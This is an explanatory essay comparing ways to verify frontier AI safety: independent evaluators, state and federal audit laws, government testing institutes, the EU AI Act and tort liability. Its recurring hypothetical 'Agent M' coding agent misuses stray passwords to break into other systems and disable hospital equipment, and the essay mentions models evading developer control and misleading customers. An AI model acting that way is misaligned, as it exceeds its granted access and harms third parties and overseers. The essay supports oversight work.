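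The signatories also want each developer to admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise, which should be free to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the evaluators would get the same access as the company's safety employees. That access would go well beyond an AAL-1 review, but it could fall short of AAL-3 if a company kept some projects from its own safety staff.

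In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) attacks the Forum's own independence. He argues that many of its twelve current members belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism. He points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of another group, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman also regards predictions that AI will destroy humanity as the work of cranks, so he is partly objecting to what these groups believe.

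These ties weaken the case for having several evaluators per company, because evaluators that share donors, advisers and assumptions may also share blind spots. The ties don't show that anyone has softened a finding, and money from a charity creates a different pressure from money paid by the developer under review.

### Too few people for the work

The specialist organisations are small. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. Transluce specialises in examining models' internals, and SecureBio in biological risks. The field probably has only a few hundred dedicated safety evaluators, including those in government. The UK's AI Security Institute is much larger than the nonprofits, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. These figures date from around the start of 2026, before the surge in demand.

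Philanthropists and AI companies provide most of the money for evaluation. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, by Koivula and Tlaie (2025), calls this funding brittle, because a small evaluator can easily come to depend on the companies it assesses. They recall that after a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association became the first of the TÜV bodies, which now inspect products from cars to medical devices.

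In reply to the staffing objection, an August 2026 article in Fortune argues that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, security companies and audit firms already have much of the expertise, and that the field instead lacks a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. A rough calculation partly supports this. If an AAL-2 audit occupied ten people for six months, a yearly audit of each of the six companies that signed the accord would take 30 person-years. A field of a few hundred people could supply that, though they already have other work.

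However, headcount can be misleading. Recent guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for expertise in subjects as different as privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety. An audit firm's thousands of accountants can't do the work of a biosecurity specialist. Brundage and colleagues judge that the field could probably provide the lower levels broadly, but couldn't immediately provide the highest levels if every developer wanted them.

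### Building the field

Brundage and colleagues propose four lines of work. To keep standards high, companies, donors, investors and insurers would fund public studies of how many audits take place and how good they are, and policymakers would create a body to oversee auditors.

To increase the supply of auditors, the field would set up an accreditation programme with specialities such as alignment or biosecurity, and train academic researchers, including graduate students, to work on audits. Auditors would also need legal protection for tests done in good faith. Otherwise a company whose share price fell after a bad report might sue an auditor with far less money. Brundage and colleagues would limit this protection to auditors who follow best practice, and they warn against rules under which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

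Demand for audits would come partly from insurers. If governments settled whether existing policies may exclude AI-related harm, businesses would know which risks they were carrying and might prefer audited models. Governments could also require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence. But if demand grows faster than supply, auditors will have an incentive to produce quick, shallow reports.

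The last line of work is technical, with research and pilots to make AAL-3 and later AAL-4 practical.

Customers and insurers have little influence over a developer that isn't trying to sell anything yet. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise releasing products. They also expect some companies to see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. Purchasing rules would not reach all of these developers, so they consider legally required audits the more comprehensive approach.

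## The case for mandatory audits by state-licensed auditors

A law that requires audits must also settle what counts as a pass and who is qualified to judge. Legislators have the authority to decide both, but they employ few people who could write a test for an AI agent. Many such people work for developers, whom voters can't remove. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that a government specify the result it wants, license private organisations to secure it, and require AI companies to hire one.

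Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on legal systems for AI. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. They set out the idea earlier in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), arguing that it differs from self-regulation because the government determines the outcomes companies must achieve.

### How a regulatory market would work

Governments that lack technical staff usually ask industry standards bodies to fill in the details. Hadfield and Clark argue that this leaves most of the details unsettled, because AI standards have so far dealt with procedure. Under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, a company sets objectives such as fairness but decides for itself what fairness means and how to measure it. Most of the people who write such standards are also engineers from the companies that will adopt them. That did little harm when nineteenth-century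 engineers wrote safety rules for steam boilers, since everyone wanted to prevent explosions. But people disagree about what makes a hiring algorithm discriminatory, and Hadfield and Clark want officials who answer to the public to settle such questions.

In a regulatory market, the government sets a required outcome. It may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public's confidence in road safety. To get a licence, a private body must show that its methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several bodies in each field, and companies choose among them and can switch. The bodies compete on price and efficiency, but in theory not on leniency, because one that falls short of the outcome risks losing its licence.

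A government might require that coding agents, such as Agent M from the earlier examples, stay below one break-in to third parties' systems per million sessions. One licensed body might have its clients send their session logs to its monitoring software. Another might instead have its staff attack the barriers around each new version of an agent. The developer would pick whichever service was cheaper or less disruptive, and officials would count the break-ins by agents from each body's clients. A body whose clients exceeded the limit would have to improve or leave the market.

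The bodies that Hadfield and Clark call private regulators would have more power than an auditor, who only reports a conclusion. They would write requirements for their clients and monitor compliance, and governments could authorise them to collect fines.

Competition is meant to attract money and talent. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments could develop the necessary technology themselves, even with first-rate engineers, because public employers are not set up to take the risks. A market would encourage people who had built safety tools inside AI companies to leave and sell those tools to others, and investors could back several approaches at once.

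The scheme could also work across borders without countries having to agree on a common test. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven licensed bodies check whether facial recognition systems treat demographic groups alike. Three examine the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels. Each country licenses the bodies whose methods it trusts, and a company hires a body licensed in every country where the company wants to sell.

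### Conditions that frontier AI may not meet

Hadfield and Clark concede that if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, it will be hard to sustain several competing regulators that each have more than one client and fear losing some. Frontier AI is close to that situation. If three licensed bodies evenly split the six companies that signed the White House Accord, each would have two clients and could lose half its income if a strict report drove one away. Other professions allow much less dependence on a single client.

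The small number of developers also weakens their suggestion that officials would find it easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies. At the frontier there might be as many regulators as companies, in which case the state would save little by supervising the regulators instead.

Officials must also be able to see whether a licensed body is achieving the outcome. They can do this when the outcome is fewer road accidents, because accidents are common enough to measure. But they can't rank verifiers by how many biological attacks their clients' models made possible, because there may be none for years whether the verifiers are good or bad, and even one attack would be unacceptable.

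Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models avoids this problem by relying on judgment. An expert group would license companies that test whether models could help terrorists make biological weapons. The tests would have to justify "high confidence" that even state-of-the-art attacks on a model would not give terrorists extra help. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and keep revising that standard. This seems workable, but the experts would in practice be judging the testers' methods, which requires much of the technical knowledge that governments are said to lack.

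A government must also be willing to take licences away. Hadfield and Clark say their model can't make up for a lack of political will, and they give two warnings from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the law shielded credit rating agencies from liability for mistaken ratings, and no government body formally supervised them. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify much of its own work on the 737 MAX. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes that the regulator had far too little money for oversight.

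### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. California and New York had already imposed transparency and reporting duties on large developers, but neither had required an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

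The audit requirement covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) appears to say that the duty to have a safety framework also begins with the audits, though the large developers already publish frameworks under California law.

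Developers must also report to the state on risks from models they use only internally, as Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) notes. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The developer hires the auditor, which must be qualified and have no financial interest in the company. Summaries of the act differ on what the auditor checks. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, while Levi and colleagues refer more broadly to the developer's compliance. The difference would matter if a developer followed its framework but reported an incident late. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send them to the state's emergency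 management agency and attorney general.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that refused to be audited could be fined no more for its first violation than Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit would cost. Bad publicity may deter a developer more than the fine does.

### Following the rules and being safe

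An audit of compliance with a company's own framework can be accurate and still provide very little evidence about safety. Suppose the framework for Agent M requires staff to test each version for unauthorised access and the head of safety to review the results before release. A compliance auditor would check that both steps took place. The developer would pass even if the test network contained no stray passwords for the agent to misuse.

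An auditor could instead judge whether the framework is adequate, meaning that a developer that followed every rule would keep the risk acceptably low. Such an auditor would object to the empty test network. Or the auditor could examine the system itself by leaving some passwords on a network and watching what the agent did. An agent can misbehave under a framework that is adequate on paper, or behave well in a test despite a poor one, so a thorough audit would cover both the framework and the system.

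A compliance auditor who reads a developer's internal records can still find out whether it skipped its own safeguards under pressure to release a model. The compliance audit is also the easiest to introduce, because the criteria already exist. Its main weakness is that the developer wrote those criteria and can reduce the risk of a bad report by promising less. After Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, for example, a compliance auditor would have had no such promise to check.

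### California registers auditors without requiring audits

California's first frontier AI law, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Before passing it, legislators removed a clause requiring independent audits. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, because they have most of the expertise, and gives government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims.

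Singer and colleagues argue that legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. They defend SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. The argument is reasonable, but because SB 53 has no audit clause, much of the evidence comes from the companies. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

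The state passed two laws in 2026 that begin to do so. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), which assess AI systems for safety and risk. To qualify, a body must have demonstrated expertise in assessing those risks and in choosing the metrics and methods, according to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating IVOs, and must convene working groups on standards and procedures. Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the Legislature.

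California thus has two tiers of checkers. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, under an earlier version of SB 813, ordinary auditors would apply minimum standards based on California law, while IVOs would be "super-auditors" able to judge whether a system went well beyond the minimum. The Assembly approved SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026).

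Neither law requires developers to undergo audits. The first version of SB 813 would have given them a reason to do so, by offering developers of certified models some legal protection if they were sued for harm. The attorney general would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. The enacted law omits both the certificates and the protection. A regulatory market depends on companies having to buy the service, but California has so far regulated only the organizations that provide it.

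In Executive Order N-9-26, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to fast-track both laws and convened a group of experts to recommend changes. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which appeared on 18 November 2026. The governor's office summarises it in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

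The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would have to undergo independent safety testing and verification throughout the training, development and deployment of their models. The state could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

Mandatory audits would give the verifiers customers. They would also stop a developer from making its audit easier by weakening its own framework, since the state would write the baseline.

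But these are recommendations, and compulsory audits would need new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the prospects for that legislation will depend heavily on his successor. The baseline standards have not been written yet, and they must be precise enough for an auditor to apply. Auditors may also not yet be able to do continuous verification, since monitoring training runs in real time is part of AAL-3.

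### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that combines mandatory audits with licensed verifiers. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that it develops one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they released in June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill still in committee in September.

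The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken more than $50 million in revenue over three years to have an annual audit of its compliance with its own framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how far a developer could weaken its promises.

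A developer with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period would also need a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would assess whether the framework and the developer's risk management in practice are adequate. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time so that the developer could not negotiate the findings before officials saw them.

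An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, metrics and staff. An under secretary of commerce would grant the licence only after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The under secretary would revoke the licence if the auditor departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete.

The IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved unacceptably dangerous. It would be protected only if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report what they find. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, so that after an accident they can show they had reported the problem, and a long list could obscure the few findings that matter.

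The bill covers only catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model that attacks computers without meaningful human oversight, or that evades its developer's control, could pose such a risk. But if Agent M only entered one client's database, the IVO might have nothing to report.

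The standard for adequacy is harder to defend. Under the bill, developers have reduced catastrophic risk enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. An IVO would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death. Hadfield and Clark developed regulatory markets to keep such decisions with governments that voters can hold to account. Officials would approve each IVO's plan and could issue minimum requirements for assessments, but unless they quantified the standard, private experts would make much of the decision.

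Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal yet for governing frontier risks. He likes that it licenses people to judge developers' frameworks without writing technical standards into law, so the methods can change as models do instead of becoming obsolete.

| Measure | Who must undergo a check | What the checker examines | Status |
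|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Compliance, including with the developer's own framework | Law; audits from 2028 |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Nobody | Compliance with state law (registered auditors); safety and risk (IVOs) | Law; agency preparing the IVO scheme |
| California report | AI companies | Safety, with baseline standards set by the state | Recommendation |
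| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending* | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVO | Developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending* | Whether catastrophic risk is acceptably low | Bill |

*Over three years, with the revenue thresholds given above.

### Capture, cost and conflicting rules

Government agencies risk capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Private regulators face an added risk of capture because they sell their services to the companies they check. Hadfield and Clark accept that a private regulator and its client could collaborate to cheat, but argue that rival verifiers would have a commercial reason to expose the cheating, and that a government with several verifiers has several sources of information. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to disclose their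 funding and audit their own staff's independence, and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report on the market each year.

These safeguards help, but the developer would still choose and pay its IVO. Some reformers would have the state assign auditors instead. The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, which is close to the protection credit rating agencies had before 2008. Unlike those agencies, an IVO could lose its licence, but if officials were reluctant to revoke one, little else would discipline a careless verifier.

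Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest developers. An audit costing several million dollars a year would be well under 1% of the AI spending of a company that had spent $10 billion in three years. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the spending thresholds let smaller companies avoid unnecessary red tape. The cost objection applies more strongly to California's recommendation of baseline standards for all AI companies. A start-up could probably meet a short list of basic requirements but could not afford months of verification for every model.

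Qualified people may be harder to find than money. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by starting the duty to hire an IVO one year after the department first licenses one with room for a client. But the bill sets no deadline for granting that first licence, so an administration that disliked the scheme could keep the duty from taking effect by finding every applicant inadequate.

Developers also complain about complying with a patchwork of state laws, and the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers. The laws are fairly similar so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that Illinois closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. Illinois also stops its cities and counties from adding their own AI rules. A developer could use much of the same paperwork in all three states.

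The complaint would become more serious if California and another state adopted different baseline standards. Hadfield and Clark propose mutual recognition, in which one jurisdiction accepts checks carried out under another's licence. A developer could then hire one verifier licensed in both Illinois and California, although the verifier would still have to apply each state's requirements.

The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach and would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency, auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could override the frontier laws of all three states. Lawyers could argue about whether the word "new" in the July bill exempts existing obligations, but California's proposed audits would clearly be at risk. A single national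 rule would be simpler for developers, but if the Commerce Department licensed no IVOs, the largest developers would face only the compliance audit, and states could not add audits of their own.

Licensing therefore depends heavily on the office that grants the licences. Hadfield and Clark admit that the office would need its own technical experts and that governments would still struggle to recruit them. Officials who could tell a good test of an agent from a bad one could also run some tests themselves.

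## The case for governments testing models themselves

Some tests of an AI model require information that only governments hold and that the developer's own staff may never see. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the tester has to know which of its answers are correct, and the correct answers are classified. The same problem would arise in testing whether Agent M, the coding agent from the earlier examples, could break into a power grid through software flaws that only an intelligence agency knows about.

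A public tester doesn't depend on fees from the developer. A legislature can also give it the power to demand access to a model and to punish a refusal, whereas a private auditor has only the rights its contract grants.

But many public testers lack that power. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard from private evaluators that they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. A government institute that tests by agreement doesn't depend on a company's fees, but it still needs the company to invite it back.

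### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test models, often before release, for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, and try to get past the developers' safeguards. No law requires developers to hand over their models, and the institute can't block a release or fine anyone. It has described itself from the start as a research body and not a regulator. It does not declare systems safe, so in assurance terms it is an evaluator rather than an auditor.

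The American counterpart also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and renamed it again in 2026, with a name that includes the words "Super Intelligence". In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but Meta is not among the five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

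By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

Its main concern is national security, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Whether Agent M misleads a customer about the quality of its work is largely outside that focus.

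In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But it did not publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so an outsider who heard that a model had done well under it would not know what the testers had required.

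### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act makes access a legal duty. The European Commission enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, and has been able to use its full powers since August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the developer to provide access to the model through a software interface or to share the source code.

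After an evaluation, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine developers for refusing access as well as for breaking the rules, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

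The act covers models that developers place on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. But several of this year's incidents happened during internal testing.

The Commission doesn't test every model, and most of the routine work falls to developers under the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. Meta refused to sign when the Code came out. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

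- The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that has already gone through the Code's risk assessment.
- The developer can also go ahead without one if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

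Both exceptions have weaknesses. The developer is the first to judge whether two models are similar enough, and testing might show that a version of Agent M that looks much like the last one is far better at guessing passwords. The search exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company is also less likely to find one if it offers unattractive terms.

Article 68 of the act adds another check, a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission set it up on 1 June 2026 with 60 members, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). At least 80% must come from the EU and its close trading partners in Europe, with no more than three from any one country. If the panel sees a concrete risk at EU level, it can issue a "qualified alert", which allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission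 to demand documents from a developer. These rules make it harder for officials to say that nobody warned them, but the Commission still decides whether to act on an alert, and its powers are too new to have much of a record.

### The joint statement and the Paris Declaration

Most countries have no institute that could test a frontier model. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement on 21 September 2026, partly to address this gap. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. The signatories want countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation, and they ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

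Twenty-two leaders signed the statement at its launch, and the Finnish foreign ministry later counted nearly 30 supporting countries. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the statement is not binding and leaves the thresholds for intervention to later negotiation. What the statement calls "mandatory" is therefore only a request to companies for now.

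Britain and France signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, along with seven other governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. Developers make a weaker commitment to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could sign without giving evaluators any new access. A more practical promise is to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository, which would help governments that can't run the tests themselves.

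### What happened when a regulator relied on Boeing

The US government has the powers over airliners that most AI testers lack. A new design can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part, and Congress has long allowed it to delegate. From 2009 Boeing ran a unit of its own employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf. The unit had about 1,500 members around the time of the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw it. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to the unit, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

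Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA.

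The House transportation committee went further in September 2020, finding that Boeing had withheld important information, including a simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew of this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who answered reported potential undue pressure. The committee also noted that the aircraft had complied with the FAA's rules. Similarly, an audit of whether an AI developer had followed its own framework would not establish that its models were safe.

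Under changes Congress made in December 2020, the FAA must approve each member of such a unit individually and can penalise supervisors who interfere with the members' work. Manufacturers must disclose details of systems like MCAS, and the FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical new features. The agency also took back the final sign-off on each new 737 MAX, and returned part of that job to Boeing only in September 2025. Even so, after a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA's administrator conceded that the agency had relied too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections.

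Legal authority was therefore not enough, because the FAA depended on the manufacturer to tell it what needed checking. An AI regulator that only read developers' test reports would be in a similar position. It would have to run, or at least rerun, some tests itself to know which claims to doubt. But no regulator could do all the testing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) puts the FAA's auditing staff at about 1,800, and the agency still delegates some of its work.

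### Money, politics and speed

AI companies pay far more than governments do. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. CAISI's entire budget would cover the computing for 25 such investigations, with nothing left for salaries. The best reply to this objection is the UK institute's size, which suggests that a government can recruit if it is willing to spend.

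The objection about political control is harder to answer. Collin Burns, CAISI's first director of 2026, had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he gave up his Anthropic shares for the job. The administration pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, now runs the White House's AI policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

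Governments are also customers of the AI companies whose models they test. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". If another part of the same government reported a flaw in an Anthropic model, readers might reasonably question its motive.

Working closely with the White House doesn't make CAISI's findings more credible, though it may bring CAISI more influence and money, as some people argue. A law that gave CAISI a director with a fixed term and a duty to publish would do more for its credibility, but as of May CAISI had no permanent legal standing. The EU's scientific panel has some of this protection, because its members can raise an alarm and are not Commission officials.

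Hatheway also objects to relying on voluntary access and to the narrow focus on security, which leaves out privacy and the integrity of information. She proposes a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and stable funding. These institutes would be further from politics, but they would still need the developers' consent or a law to access the models.

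Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, criticizes the joint statement in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, arguing that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer intrusion. This is a good argument against waiting for a treaty. It also supports public testing, because the European Commission already has the power to evaluate models.

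### Dividing the work

Stein and colleagues looked at who does the checking in nine regulated fields, mostly in the United States. Public bodies did more of it where the possible harm to outsiders was great and poorly understood, where claims were expensive to verify, and where auditors had to see sensitive information. Aviation and cybersecurity at nuclear plants were among the fields where public bodies did the most checking. Private auditors did most of the work on radio devices and company accounts.

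They propose a similar split for AI:

| Kind of check | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Tests for critical risks that need deep access to a model or sensitive information | Public bodies, or experts they appoint |
| Audits of governance and most audits of security | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Standard benchmark tests through an ordinary interface | Private evaluators under public oversight |

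A government team with security clearances would test whether Agent M could attack a power grid. A private auditor would check whether the developer's staff followed the release procedure, and an evaluator would run the standard tests. Officials would accredit both the auditor and the evaluator and review samples of their work.

Even this limited role would need hundreds of public auditors in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. This is a rough estimate, which Stein and colleagues made by scaling other regulators' staff to the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024. They got 100 to 200 people using medical device regulation as the model, and 1,250 to 2,000 using nuclear cybersecurity. They suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited outside experts for surges in work, and that industry fees cover part of the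 cost. Compulsory fees put less pressure on auditors to please a developer than direct payment does, because the developer can't withdraw them after a bad report.

The study describes who audits in each field but does not measure how well the auditing works. It places aviation among the fields with the heaviest public involvement, yet the FAA delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX. Stein and colleagues observe that in several fields, including aviation, regulators learned by working directly with companies, then handed more of the auditing to private firms as standards matured. An AI regulator that did the same would have to keep enough experts on staff to recognise when it had delegated too much.

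## The case for liability and insurance

Courts act after harm occurs, so they don't have to know in advance where a model will fail. The FAA missed the fault in the 737 MAX partly because Boeing didn't tell it where to look, but the passengers' families could still sue after the crashes. Supporters of liability want the prospect of such lawsuits to change what companies do beforehand. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause will keep buying verification as long as each extra dollar spent on it reduces expected damages by more than a dollar, so no official has to decide how much checking is enough. An auditor that expects to pay for a wrong report has a similar reason to do enough work.

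Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes the case for liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He starts from the fact that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. Governments can tax carbon dioxide emissions, a similar problem, because one tonne does about as much damage as another. Nobody can say how much danger a particular training run adds, so a tax on AI risk would be guesswork. But after an AI system causes harm, people can often trace the harm to that system and its developer.

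### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose Agent M finds a stray password, enters a hospital's network and switches off equipment, injuring a patient. The patient's case against the developer depends on which kind of liability applies.

Under negligence, the patient must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Negligence is California's general rule, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The patient would need experts to explain what a careful developer would have done. The developer would reply that it had run the same tests as other developers, and might produce an auditor's report as evidence.

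Under strict liability, a developer is liable for the harm it causes even if it was careful. US courts apply this rule to activities that remain unusually dangerous even when people take care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and wants the law to treat frontier AI development the same way.

Product liability is a form of strict liability for defective products, including defects in their design or warnings. The patient could argue that a safer design would have blocked unfamiliar networks. But courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, which brings back many of the questions about care. US courts also haven't settled when software counts as a product. They could address the question in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which brings together lawsuits from Los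 Angeles and San Francisco. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads defective design, failure to warn, negligence and "negligent undertaking", the claim that someone took on a protective task and did it carelessly.

California's *AB 316* (GovBuddy) bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly to blame. In the example, the developer might blame whoever left the password unsecured.

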